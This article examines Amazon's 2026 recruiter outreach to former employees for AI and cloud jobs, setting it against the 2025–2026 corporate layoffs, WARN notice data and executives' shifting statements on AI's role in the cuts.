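# Amazon's 2026 outreach to former employees for AI and cloud jobs

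## What is boomerang hiring, and how is Amazon's workforce made up?

In September 2026, the news site Business Insider reported that recruiters at Amazon, the American retail and cloud computing company, were inviting former employees to apply for open jobs, including some in artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 positions since October 2025, and a spokeswoman said the company could consider people it had laid off, according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026).

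Boomerang hiring is recruiters' term for rehiring people who left a company and spent time elsewhere. Amazon was doing this long before its recent job cuts. In *Top reasons former AWS employees are coming back* (2022), AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said it was on pace to more than double its boomerang hires that year, but gave no number. The 2026 case attracted attention because a large employer cut staff and then sought to recruit former employees. How much can be inferred from that depends on who those former employees were and which part of the company they had left.

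### What AWS sells, and who works there

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs data centres and rents out mainly computing power, storage and databases, so that a bank or a hospital can pay for the capacity it uses instead of buying servers. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for July to September 2026, 39% more than a year earlier. AWS accounted for about 23% of Amazon's total sales of $201.9 billion, but about 63% of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion).

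AI is a growing part of what AWS rents out. AWS's Bedrock service lets customers run trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on Amazon's machines, which engineers call "inference". AWS also sells tools for building AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In 2026 it previewed a sandbox, a walled-off space in which the customer sets rules for what an agent may do and access.

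The staff behind these products do different kinds of work. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning specialists prepare the data, train and test models, and build the software that delivers a model's answers quickly and affordably. Cloud engineers write and maintain the underlying storage, networking and computing services. Solutions architects work with customers to design the systems those customers will run on AWS.

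AWS also employs many people who build nothing technical. The returning employees it profiled included a recruiter in Bangalore, along with a manager of solutions architects in London and the general manager of a service for running packaged software. One of the recruiters in the September 2026 story worked for AWS Finance. A "cloud job" at Amazon can be an accountant's job, so the number of openings at AWS is a poor measure of the demand for AI engineers.

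### Corporate employees and everyone else

Most people who work for Amazon pick, pack, sort and deliver goods. Fortune (2025) put the company's corporate employees, meaning its office and technical workers, at about 350,000 in October 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of a total workforce of roughly 1.56 million.

Amazon updates the larger number every quarter. Its results for the second quarter of 2026 show 1,560,000 employees at the end of March 2025, 1,578,000 that September and 1,595,000 at the end of June 2026. These figures include full-time and part-time employees but not contractors or temporary personnel. The smaller number, 350,000, is much less reliable. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, traced it to early 2023, when Amazon last gave a public figure, and news stories have kept using it since.

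The layoffs fell on corporate employees, the smaller part of Amazon's workforce. *Amazon Layoffs*, published in CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, noted that Amazon was not cutting warehouse workers and calculated that 30,000 jobs came to about 9% of the corporate workforce. That would be about 2% of all Amazon employees. The 9% figure is the useful one for understanding the effect on office and technical work, but it relies on an old corporate headcount. If the true corporate count in late 2025 was 320,000, the cuts took a bit more than 9%; if it was 380,000, they took just under 8%. Either share is large for one company to cut in a few months.

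In October 2026 Amazon said it would hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the holidays, up from 250,000 the year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Although that is ten times the number of corporate jobs cut and nearly as many as the whole corporate workforce, it has almost no bearing on whether a laid-off software engineer can get a job at Amazon. Seasonal hiring hardly shows up in the quarterly totals either. Amazon counted 1,578,000 employees at the end of September 2025 and 1,576,000 at the end of December, with a holiday season in between.

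### Leaving and coming back

A layoff is the loss of a job because the employer cut the role, whereas a dismissal is for misconduct or poor work. A voluntary leaver is someone who resigned, perhaps for a better offer, to care for a parent, or in objection to Amazon's return-to-office policy, which has required corporate employees to work in the office five days a week since January 2, 2025.

A boomerang employee may have been laid off or have chosen to leave. *The Ultimate Guide to Rehiring a Former Employee*, written for employers by the job site Indeed, uses the term for any worker who returns "after prior employment and separation", and mentions both layoffs and departures for another opportunity. Much of the writing about boomerangs, though, concerns people who left voluntarily. AWS's 2022 article is about people who left for other companies, or to attend to their personal lives, and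 found that they missed AWS. Its best-known example is Adam Selipsky, who left as a vice president in 2016 and returned in 2021 as chief executive of AWS.

The statistics can have the same slant. IT Brew (2023), a newsletter for technology workers, cited research by the workforce analytics company Visier, which found that 28% of "new hires" between January 2019 and April 2022 were boomerangs, defined as people who had resigned from the same firm within the previous 36 months. This figure doesn't measure a laid-off worker's chance of returning, because it excludes layoffs and is a share of hires, not of leavers. Derler, who worked on the research, doubted that the positive account of boomerang employees could apply to people the employer had laid off.

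Labour economists call the return of a laid-off worker to the same employer a recall. In the textbook case, a car factory sends its workers home while it refits the assembly line, then calls them back to the same jobs a few weeks later. Both sides expect the return from the start. Amazon's corporate layoffs were not of that type, because the company offered severance pay and help with finding work elsewhere. Rehiring someone it had laid off would still count as a recall in the broad sense, but that person might well return to different work.

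The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that Paige Cipriani, one of the 18,000 people Amazon laid off in early 2023, returned to the company about four months later. Cipriani rejoined the same social marketing team, but in a newly opened position with a different line of business. The team evidently wanted Cipriani back. Cipriani's account suggests that the old role stayed cut, though it is hard to say whether Amazon had reversed its decision about that role.

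Rehire eligibility is the employer's record of whether a former employee may be hired again. Recruiters can consider someone who is eligible, but eligibility doesn't guarantee a job. In 2023 an employee asked Ian Wilson, a human resources vice president at AWS, about hiring back people whom Amazon had laid off. Wilson answered that "so many of those folks are eligible to rehire", according to a recording that Insider obtained and Gizmodo reported on. Amazon had a hiring freeze at the time, so an eligible person might have had no job to apply for.

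### Two engineers and one headline

Maya and Tom are two invented engineers who both worked on machine learning at AWS. Maya resigned in the spring of 2025 to join a start-up. Tom stayed until January 2026, when Amazon cut his role. He looked for another job inside the company, found none, and left with severance pay. In September 2026 a recruiter writes to both of them, and by November both are working on AI agents at AWS.

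"Amazon rehires former employees" would be an accurate headline for either of them, but Maya's return is not evidence about the layoffs, because Amazon never decided that it could do without her. It might have matched the start-up's offer if it had had the chance. Rehiring her is ordinary recruitment, in which a former colleague is attractive because the company already knows their work.

How much Tom's return bears on the layoffs depends on his new job. If Amazon has hired him to do what he did before January, it has in effect undone one of its cuts, after paying severance and losing some months of work. If Tom used to maintain a product that Amazon closed, and now builds something that did not exist then, both decisions may have been sensible, because the company had too many people in one place and too few in another. It would still be fair to criticize Amazon for not moving Tom in January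 instead of laying him off, but that is different from saying it cut a job it needed.

News coverage of the outreach did not always distinguish laid-off workers from other former employees. Business Standard wrote of former employees, "including some who were laid off". The title of a TechRadar article, *Amazon is looking to hire back 'boomerang' workers it previously laid off* (Hale, 2026), mentions only those who were laid off, so a reader who saw just the title would think Amazon was reversing its layoffs.

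### Cutting and hiring at the same time

Large employers both lay people off and advertise jobs in most years, since people resign and retire all the time and work moves from one product to another. Guzman (2023), in *Amazon is trying to fill hundreds of open jobs*, found new or updated listings in several parts of the business in January 2023, during what was then the largest round of job cuts in Amazon's history.

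Gross exits are all the people who leave a company in a period, for any reason, and gross hires are all the people who join. Headcount figures show only the net change, which is hires minus exits. Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 office workers, lays off 100 of them and loses another 60 to resignation. The table shows two versions of that year that differ only in hiring.

| | Little hiring | Much hiring |
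|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Layoffs | 100 | 100 |
| Resignations | 60 | 60 |
| Gross exits | 160 | 160 |
| Gross hires | 90 | 190 |
| Net change | −70 | +30 |
| Staff at the end | 930 | 1,030 |

In the right-hand column, the company has grown despite laying off a tenth of its staff. The 100 people who lost their jobs are in much the same position on the day they leave in either year, but they have better odds of being rehired in the second.

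Boomerang employees are part of gross hires, so they don't need a separate line. If 18 of the 90 hires in the left-hand column used to work for the company, one in five new hires is a boomerang. If 13 of those 18 had resigned and five were among the 100 laid off, 95 of the laid-off workers still did not come back.

Amazon announced cuts and hiring together from the beginning. In a published message in October 2025, Beth Galetti, the company's head of human resources, told staff that Amazon would be "reducing in some areas and hiring in others", with an overall reduction of about 14,000 corporate roles. Read literally, that figure is net of hiring. In her next message, in January 2026, Galetti said that new reductions would affect about 16,000 roles and that hiring would continue in "strategic areas" (Amazon, 2026). This second figure seems to be gross, counting only the cuts. The familiar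 total of 30,000 may therefore combine a net figure with a gross one, and it does not show how far the corporate workforce has shrunk.

The 30,000 figure is the number of roles Amazon cut, not the number of people who left. Amazon gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another role inside the company. Anyone who found one is still counted in the cuts, but did not leave and is neither a new hire nor a boomerang.

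Amazon's overall headcount does not show how much its corporate workforce changed. Total headcount rose by 17,000 between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026, a period that covers both announcements and the 90 days after each. If the corporate workforce fell by the full 30,000, the rest of Amazon must have added 47,000 people. If new corporate hiring offset half of the cuts, so that the corporate workforce fell by only 15,000, the rest added 32,000. Both possibilities fit the published total, and only a current count of corporate employees could distinguish between them.

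## What did the recruiters' emails say, and how did Amazon respond?

The only direct evidence of whom Amazon invited back is a set of recruiters' emails, which Business Insider obtained and described in September 2026 along with comments from an Amazon spokeswoman. Other outlets soon retold the article in English, Chinese, Russian and Swedish. Nearly everything publicly known about the outreach comes from that article, so agreement among the retellings is not independent confirmation. Differences among them help show where a writer has exaggerated a detail.

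The most detailed retelling is in Chinese: 凤凰网's *内部邮件曝光* (2026), whose title means "Internal emails exposed", on the news portal also known as ifeng.

### The emails from the AI agent organisation

In August 2026, recruiters for Amazon's AI agent organisation emailed former employees who had worked on AI and machine learning to invite them to discuss open jobs. Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president, oversees that organisation, and one recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". In one email that Business Insider saw, the recruiter wrote "A lot has changed since you were here" and then mentioned "really compelling work" in AI and machine learning, Business Standard reported.

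The name came from a recruiter, and it doesn't show how large or formal the effort was. A recruiter could give such a name to a funded programme with hiring targets, or to a week of emails to a list of old colleagues. No outlet reported that Sivasubramanian chose the name or started the effort, or that Amazon used the name anywhere else. *Amazon зовёт обратно сотрудников, которых сама уволила* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, left out the word "Swami's" and explained the rest of the name as a programme for bringing back former employees, which makes one organisation's effort look company-wide. Still, several people received invitations in the same month and a recruiter had a name for the effort, so it was more organised than a single recruiter contacting one engineer they remembered.

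凤凰网 also presented the emails as a sign that Amazon is using its former employees to compete with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for AI specialists. This is a plausible but journalistic interpretation. The published lines from the emails don't mention a rival or any difficulty filling the jobs.

### The email from AWS Finance

A recruiter for AWS Finance wrote to a former employee who had left Amazon on good terms. According to 凤凰网, the recruiter said this person would need only one short round of interviews before moving to an offer. Business Standard more cautiously described a faster process that could lead to an offer. No outlet gave the email's date, described the job, or reported whether the person replied.

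The recruiter also asked whether the return-to-office policy had been a main reason for leaving, and explained that the answer would help Amazon match the person's preferences about remote work and location when it got in touch in future. The recruiter said they understood such concerns, but published accounts of the email include no offer of remote work. Even if the policy never changes, the question could help a recruiter identify people who would turn down an office job.

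In its 2022 article about returning employees, AWS listed remote work among the top reasons for coming back. It gave the example of Hermann Schloss, who had once worked in the Luxembourg offices and by then had a home office.

It is unclear how many people were offered a shorter process. Darth Sahara wrote that recruiters offered it in certain cases, and Stenlund (2026), in *Amazon kryper till korset*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, also used the plural. Neither described a case other than the one in AWS Finance. The subheading of the Russian article presents an accelerated offer as Amazon's general terms for former employees. Stenlund was more careful about the office question, writing that a recruiter had asked it in at least one case.

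### Amazon's reply

Haley Silva, the Amazon spokeswoman, told Business Insider that rehiring former employees had long been part of normal recruiting across the company, and that the outreach was not a new programme for AI or cloud computing. She said Amazon was hiring for current openings and that eligible former employees could include people it had laid off. She also said the company was not specifically looking for people who had left because of the return-to-office policy, and that its attendance requirements had not changed. "We're always interested in connecting with talented people," Silva said, referring to both new candidates and former employees.

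Silva also spoke to Moneywise, a personal finance site. She again called rehiring normal and longstanding, and said that Amazon's rehire and interview practices were consistent across the company (Ramesh, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help*). Moneywise quoted the same sentence from her that Business Insider published, so it probably received the same prepared statement. The article is a second confirmation of Amazon's position but adds nothing about the emails.

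No outlet reported that Silva disputed the emails. She objected to the idea that they were part of a new strategy for AI hiring, and the AWS Finance email gives her some support, because a recruiter in a part of the company that doesn't build AI was doing much the same thing. But Amazon can run a new recruiting drive under a general policy of rehiring people. Recruiters for one organisation who write to former AI and machine learning staff in the same month, under a name of their own, are running a targeted drive, however old the policy is. Silva's statement doesn't rule this out. As Stenlund reported it, she denied that there was a new initiative limited to AI or cloud services.

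Her point about the office policy is also compatible with the finance recruiter's question, because the recruiter had already chosen whom to email before asking about the policy. The answers would, however, make it possible to choose people later based on why they left.

The claim of consistent interview practices is harder to reconcile with the emails. The finance recruiter described a single short round, but the published accounts do not establish whether that is standard for any former employee in good standing or was an exception.

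### How old is the practice?

Amazon's record supports the word "longstanding" for rehiring in general. AWS's article includes Jen Letourneau, who had been away for five years, and Ravi Bhatta, who had left in 2016. Both returned in 2019. Alina Andriianova left in 2021 and returned early the next year. AWS published the article on October 19, 2022, shortly before Amazon's large job cuts of that winter began, so those cuts could not have caused the increase in boomerang hires it announced.

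Amazon's recruiting of former warehouse workers also supports the word "companywide." On a recruiting page for them, Amazon promises that they can "get rehired faster than before" and takes questions about returning to a different shift or site. Warehouse hiring has little in common with recruiting machine learning engineers, but the page shows that Amazon seeks out former employees for more than office jobs.

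For people Amazon laid off, the best early evidence is the rest of AWS executive Ian Wilson's answer about rehiring them, given at an internal town hall, apparently in February 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Leaked Audio Suggests Amazon Is Considering Giving Laid Off Workers Their Jobs* (2023), after the remark about eligibility, Wilson asked how the company could "proactively extend an invitation" to those who were ready to return and make those opportunities available. Wilson also called rehiring "top of mind".

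In early 2023, eligibility was already settled, but Wilson apparently had not yet worked out how to invite laid-off people back, and the hiring freeze limited what AWS could do. Darth Sahara therefore overstated the case in citing Wilson's remarks as evidence that Amazon had already launched rehiring after its layoffs. The idea was at least three and a half years old by August 2026, when recruiters did something similar to what Wilson had described and wrote to former employees who had not yet applied.

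At least one laid-off employee, Paige Cipriani, returned to Amazon within months of the 2023 cuts. The LinkedIn post announcing the return, as People Matters' *Amazon's layoff* quoted it, doesn't mention whether a recruiter made contact first. One case cannot show how common such returns were, or whether AWS acted on Wilson's suggestion in an organised way before 2026.

Amazon has become more open about the subject. In 2023 a spokesperson told Insider (now Business Insider) that Wilson's quotes lacked context. In 2026 Silva said on the record that laid-off people could be eligible. "Longstanding" is therefore well supported as a description of Amazon's rehiring of people who left by choice, and of its rule that laid-off people may return. The only public evidence from before 2026 that Amazon actively invited laid-off people back is one executive's unanswered question.

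### Did a laid-off person receive one of the emails?

No published account identifies a recipient whom Amazon had laid off. The person who heard from AWS Finance almost certainly hadn't been laid off. The recruiter asked whether the office policy drove them away, which implies that they chose to leave, and the phrase "on good terms" also suggests a resignation.

It is harder to tell whether Amazon had laid off the people who received the AI agent organisation's emails, because the accounts describe their former work but not how they left. "A lot has changed since you were here" sounds meant for someone who left years ago, but AI products change so quickly that a recruiter could also have sent it to someone whose role Amazon cut in January 2026 and who left that spring, after the usual 90-day internal job search.

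Several outlets nevertheless stated as fact that Amazon was contacting people it had laid off. Business Standard and 凤凰网 both said so in their opening sentences, and Ramesh attributed it to the emails. Business Insider may know how each recipient left and may have said so in its own article, but the only specific support in the retellings is Silva's remark that eligible people can include those who were laid off. That is a weaker claim than saying that a recruiter had written to any of them.

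The wording became stronger as the story travelled:

- The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Amazon Reaches Out To Former Employees For AI And Cloud Jobs* (2026), began with Amazon contacting "some former employees who were laid off", and so dropped everyone who had resigned.
- Kumar, in *Amazon Reaches Out To Former Employees For AI, Machine Learning And Cloud*, wrote in the summary above the article that some of those contacted had lost their jobs in the recent cuts. Silva, as quoted, did not say which cuts she meant.
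- Stenlund also wrote that the group included people laid off recently, and added that some of the farewells may have been premature. The Swedish headline is an idiom for humbly admitting a mistake.
- Darth Sahara's headline translates as "Amazon is calling back employees it laid off itself".

Amazon has had more than one large round of layoffs, so it matters which round the contacted workers were cut in. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, reported that Amazon cut 27,000 jobs between November 2022 and April 2023. If a recruiter approached someone in August 2026 who had lost a job in that period, it would not be evidence that Amazon regretted its 2025 or 2026 cuts.

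Gizmodo had drawn a similar unsupported conclusion in 2023, when it took Wilson's remarks as a sign that Amazon might regret the cuts. In the quoted remarks, Wilson treated time at Amazon as valuable experience but expressed no regret. An executive could value that experience even in people whose jobs the company no longer needed.

Even an email to a recently laid-off person would be weak evidence that Amazon had changed its mind. The Spokesman-Review described how outside recruiting firms working for technology companies, particularly on contract jobs, contacted so many people in 2023 that they approached workers those same companies had just cut. One recruiter kept telling a former Microsoft worker that "you'd be perfect for Microsoft", and the worker had to explain the situation three times. The recruiters in 2026 knew they were writing to former Amazon employees, but they may not have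 known or cared why each person had left.

### How large was the outreach?

No outlet appears to have reported how many people the recruiters contacted or interviewed, or how many Amazon hired. Silva gave no figures in the comments that Business Insider and Moneywise published. The published accounts do not name anyone who returned to Amazon because of these emails.

Suppose, for illustration, that recruiters emailed 500 former employees and hired 10. Even if Amazon had laid off all ten in the recent cuts, it would have rehired only one person for every 3,000 roles it eliminated. At that rate, it would need to send 150,000 emails to fill 3,000 jobs, a tenth of the number it cut. The rate could be much better, since former employees are probably easier to hire than strangers. But even if one email in five led to a hire, Amazon would need to send 15,000. That would still be a very large campaign,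 and the published evidence covers only one organisation's emails to an unknown number of people and a finance recruiter's email to one other person.

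## Which jobs did Amazon cut, and what reasons did it give?

Amazon's layoffs included AI specialists, though the company has not said how many. Most of the cuts came in two large rounds three months apart, and several small rounds followed in the second half of 2026.

### The rounds, from October 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Corporate jobs cut | Units named in news reports |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | About 14,000 | Devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources, AWS |
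| January 28, 2026 | About 16,000 | AWS, Prime Video, devices, advertising, last-mile delivery, retail, artificial general intelligence |
| October 7, 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly Stores, which runs the shopping website |
| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
| December 1, 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources |

Employees told Reuters which units Amazon cut in October 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried the report. When Reuters asked Amazon for details, the company pointed to its public post, which does not list the units. For the January cuts, SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, also relied on Reuters and noted that Amazon had not specified the departments. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026), also drawing on Reuters, adds retail and the artificial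 general intelligence group, which develops Amazon's own large AI models.

The first two rounds, in October and January, make up the 30,000 job cuts. They covered 4% and about 4.6% of the corporate workforce, or about 8.6% together. They look more like one restructuring in two stages than two separate decisions. Michigan Public (2025) noted that before the October announcement, news reports citing company insiders had put the total at up to 30,000. In January Galetti, the human resources chief, wrote that some teams had not completed their changes in October. The January round is therefore poor evidence of how Amazon judged the results of the October round.

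The new total is about 11% higher than Amazon's previous record, the 27,000 jobs it cut in 2022 and 2023. CRN adds the two waves together to get 57,000 corporate layoffs under Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in mid-2021. Anyone Amazon laid off in 2023, rehired and then laid off again is counted twice in that figure.

The rounds in late 2026 were much smaller. On October 7, during a two-day sale, Amazon confirmed job cuts. A person familiar with the matter put them at fewer than 1,000, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). The cuts affected employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering among the affected teams. A second October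 round followed three weeks later. *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs* (Miller, 2026) puts it at "hundreds" of jobs, while Human Resources Director gives a figure of about 250. The December round came during re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas, and affected fewer than 1,000 employees, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026).

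Even if the October 7 and December rounds each cut nearly 1,000 jobs, the three rounds together add only about 2,200 to the 30,000. News reports on these rounds do not list AWS among the main units affected.

In her January memo, Galetti told staff that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan", but that every team would keep evaluating itself and "make adjustments as appropriate". The later rounds were consistent with this, since none of them was broad. Galetti had not promised an end to layoffs, and in the summer Amazon began filing new layoff notices in its home state.

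### Occupations in the layoff notices

The best public evidence of who lost their jobs is in WARN notices, which the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires employers to file, usually at least 60 days before a large layoff. A typical notice, which Amazon (2026) sent to Virginia officials on January 28, 2026, lists the addresses of five stores that Amazon was closing, the date the job cuts would begin, and the number of people with each job title. The Fairfax store, for example, had 30 food production associates and 90 retail store associates.

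The Virginia notice covers 691 people, none of whom are among the 30,000 corporate job cuts. Amazon was also closing all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores that week, and those cuts are easy to confuse with the corporate ones because the dates match. Published filings show no comparable Virginia notice for the October cuts, although Amazon's second headquarters is there. Amazon told ARLnow, a local news site, that the October cuts had no significant impact on the headquarters.

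The most useful notices are from Washington state, where Amazon has its main headquarters. The company reported 2,303 corporate layoffs there in October 2025 and 2,198 in January 2026, together about 15% of the 30,000 job cuts. The Seattle region has more than 50,000 of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, or about 14%. Washington's share of the layoffs was therefore close to its share of the corporate workforce, which is some reason to treat its notices as a guide to the cuts elsewhere. The notices are a weaker guide to which occupations were cut, since a headquarters has its own mix of jobs.

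Software development engineers, Amazon's title for most of its programmers, were the largest group in both Washington lists. GeekWire found that they made up more than 600 of the 2,303 jobs on the October list, or about 26%. That list also includes more than 500 manager-level titles, as well as jobs in recruiting, human resources, marketing, advertising and law.

Amazon's January list of job cuts in Washington was more technical than its October list. More than half the positions were in its core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire, and few were the legal, tax and advertising sales jobs that had appeared in October. Amazon also cut senior and principal employees, who are experienced specialists. The January cuts therefore fell more heavily on the kinds of people an AI or cloud team might later want to hire.

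CNBC compiled layoff notices for the October round from Washington, California, New York and New Jersey. Nearly 40% of the more than 4,700 layoffs in those states were engineering positions, NDTV reported. That share is higher than GeekWire's 26% for Washington at least partly because GeekWire counted one family of job titles, whereas "engineering" can also include data engineers, security engineers and software testers.

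If the Washington share held for all 14,000 people in the October round, Amazon would have cut about 3,600 software engineers. CNBC's share would give about 5,500 engineers of all kinds. Both figures are probably too high, because Amazon concentrates its engineers in places like Seattle and Silicon Valley. But the total was probably at least about 2,000 engineers, since CNBC found roughly 1,800 in four states.

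GeekWire noted that the January list included many people with the titles "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" in software and product teams, and reasonably took this as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. However, technical program managers and product managers often coordinate projects or decide what a product should do without having any staff, and cutting those jobs removes no layer between an engineer and the chief executive. The 500 manager-level titles in October may include many such jobs.

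### How many were AI specialists or AWS staff?

Applied scientists are the group most like the former employees the AI agent organisation wanted to reach. At Amazon, an applied scientist typically designs machine learning methods and helps turn them into products, while a research scientist does more analysis and experimentation. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* lists both titles among the larger groups in the January notice but gives no numbers. It also lists senior managers of applied science and a director of research science.

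The October round also reached such people. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* reported that an applied scientist with four years at Amazon wrote on LinkedIn that the cuts had "deeply affected" her organisation. She worked in visual search, which lets shoppers look for a product with a photograph instead of words. Visual search depends on machine learning, so Amazon was cutting some AI work while it invested in other AI work.

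Her job title does not show whether she could move to a team that builds AI agents. Training a model to recognise a lamp in a photograph involves some of the same mathematics as getting a language model to carry out a task in several steps, but the two require different tools and experience. A recruiter might count specialists in either as "AI and machine learning" people, though a hiring manager might not.

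The number of AWS employees among the 30,000 is unknown. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* reports that AWS confirmed it had made cuts in January, but declined to say how many people it had laid off, in which roles or in which parts of the business. The job titles in the notices do not always show who worked for AWS, because a software development engineer could work on cloud databases or on the shopping website. The number of solutions architects laid off would be a better indication, since they mostly help customers use AWS. CRN lists them among the larger groups cut in Washington, but nobody appears to have published a count.

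Amazon continued to cut technical staff after the two large rounds. On August 31, 2026, it notified Washington state of 121 more layoffs, which included software development engineers and "various scientist roles", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations*. That month, recruiters for Amazon's AI agent organisation were also emailing former employees to invite them back. The job titles alone don't show whether any of the 121 could have done the jobs the recruiters were trying to fill.

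### What the notices leave out

Most of the 30,000 job cuts do not appear in any easily available notice. The four states CNBC covered account for about a third of the October cuts. For January, a public dataset of US WARN notices lists 2,198 jobs in Washington, 433 in Santa Clara County in California, 240 in New Jersey and 135 in New York. These total about 3,000, less than a fifth of the 16,000 January cuts, and some of the New York and New Jersey jobs may have been in stores.

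The dataset is incomplete. For October 2025, the only entries that fit the corporate cuts are 2,303 in Washington and 72 in Jersey City, together about half of what CNBC found. It also includes entries unrelated to office work, such as two in Florida in 2026 for 494 and 616 people, in towns where Amazon runs warehouses. The column's total therefore leaves out some corporate cuts and includes many jobs that are not corporate.

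Much of the gap exists because the federal act does not cover employees in India or Britain, or small offices where only a few people lose their jobs. States also publish different amounts of detail.

A notice can also overstate a layoff because, like the 30,000 figure, it includes people who later find another job inside Amazon. Jobs cut in the same round can end months apart. For the October round in Washington, CRN found separation dates from January 26 to May 26, 2026. Some people in that round were therefore still Amazon employees when the company announced the January round, and could not yet have been rehired as former employees.

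Some notices cover people outside the announced rounds. In December 2025 Amazon reported another 84 job cuts in Washington, including software engineering, recruiting and design roles. The company told GeekWire that these were individual business decisions, unrelated to the 14,000. It had to report them because a new state law requires employers to disclose all terminations within 90 days of an earlier notice. By contrast, when Amazon filed a notice for 95 Washington jobs in November 2026, a spokesperson said they were part of cuts already announced, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). Adding those 95 to Amazon's announced totals would count them twice.

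The largest omission in Amazon's August 2026 notice, for judging AI's part in the layoffs, is the reason for them. Washington asks employers whether a layoff is due to relocation or to contracting out the work, as the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* explains. Amazon denied that either would result and gave no other reason for the cuts. A company that replaced a team with software could file almost the same document as one that closed a failed product.

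### What Amazon said about AI and the cuts

The notices don't include reasons for the cuts, so the public explanation comes from what Amazon's executives wrote and said. The most direct statement about AI was Jassy's message to employees in June 2025, four months before the first round. Jassy wrote that as Amazon used more generative AI and agents, it would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of jobs. Jassy found it hard to know "exactly where this nets out over time", but expected that within the next few years efficiency gains from AI "will reduce our total corporate workforce".

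Jassy was forecasting a net decline, which allowed for hiring in some jobs, and he did not give a size or a date. He also advised employees to learn about AI, saying those who became "conversant" in it would be well placed.

In the memo of October 28, 2025, Amazon gave organisational reasons first. Galetti described the cuts as a continuation of earlier work on "reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards the company's biggest bets. She then explained why a company that was doing well should cut jobs, saying that the world was changing quickly and that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". She wrote that companies could now innovate much faster, so Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up.

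AI can lead to job cuts in several ways. Software may do work that employees used to do. A company may also cut its payroll to help pay for data centres and chips, or it may expect AI to speed up its rivals and decide that a flatter organisation could respond sooner. Galetti made the last of these arguments. Her phrase about shifting resources to the biggest bets is compatible with cutting payroll to fund data centres and chips, although she did not say that the bets were in AI. She did not write that AI was doing the work of the 14,000.

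News organisations differed on how AI was connected to the cuts. *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) reported that Amazon was cutting the jobs as it spent more on AI and reduced costs elsewhere, which suggests that payroll savings were helping to fund AI. GeekWire discussed the loss of software engineers alongside the spread of AI coding tools, including Amazon's Kiro, which suggests that software was replacing programmers. One CRN article gave the reasons for the October cuts as organisational changes and "AI transformation", while another gave them as organisational changes and restructuring, without mentioning AI. The memo could support either summary.

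On Amazon's quarterly earnings call later that week, Jassy attributed the layoffs to culture. He said the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with more people and more layers, which can weaken the "ownership" of those who do the work. By ownership he meant the freedom to make decisions, especially "two-way door" decisions, Amazon's term for choices that are easy to reverse.

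Jassy repeated the argument at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with the technology news site The Information. He said that Amazon had hired too many people during the pandemic and now held "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". He said people had stopped bringing recommendations because they knew that someone would make the decision three meetings later. He also said that Amazon was not replacing the laid-off workers with AI, according to OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026).

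About a week later, in its memo of January 28, 2026, Amazon did not mention AI. Galetti gave the reason as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". The closest she came to October's language was "a world that's changing faster than ever", and she did not say what was changing it. Two AWS executives, Prasad Kalyanaraman and Colleen Aubrey, sent their own staff a similar message about staying "nimble" and becoming the world's largest start-up. Aubrey ran a business called Applied AI Solutions, but the passages CRN published from their memo also contain no mention of AI.

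Jassy's June forecast and his October denial can both be true, because the forecast concerned the next few years and the denial concerned one round of cuts. By saying "not right now at least," he also left open the possibility of later cuts due to AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with Galetti's October memo. If AI was an important reason for Amazon to become leaner, then it had something to do with the layoffs, even though it replaced nobody. The simplest explanation is that Jassy was denying only that AI had taken over people's work. He did not put it so narrowly on the call, but came closer to doing so at Davos.

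Amazon left AI out of the January memo, but that does not show it had changed its mind about the cause of the cuts. Both rounds were part of the same restructuring, and the October memo's line about AI had already drawn a good deal of unwelcome attention. Amazon may have wanted a shorter text that was harder to misread, or it may equally have wanted to avoid a true but unpopular explanation. We can't tell which from the wording alone, and what happened to the work after the people left is a better test.

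By January, more than 1,200 Amazon employees had signed an open letter criticising the company's AI strategy, GeekWire reported. They wanted a say in how Amazon used AI, including whether and how it carried out AI-related layoffs.

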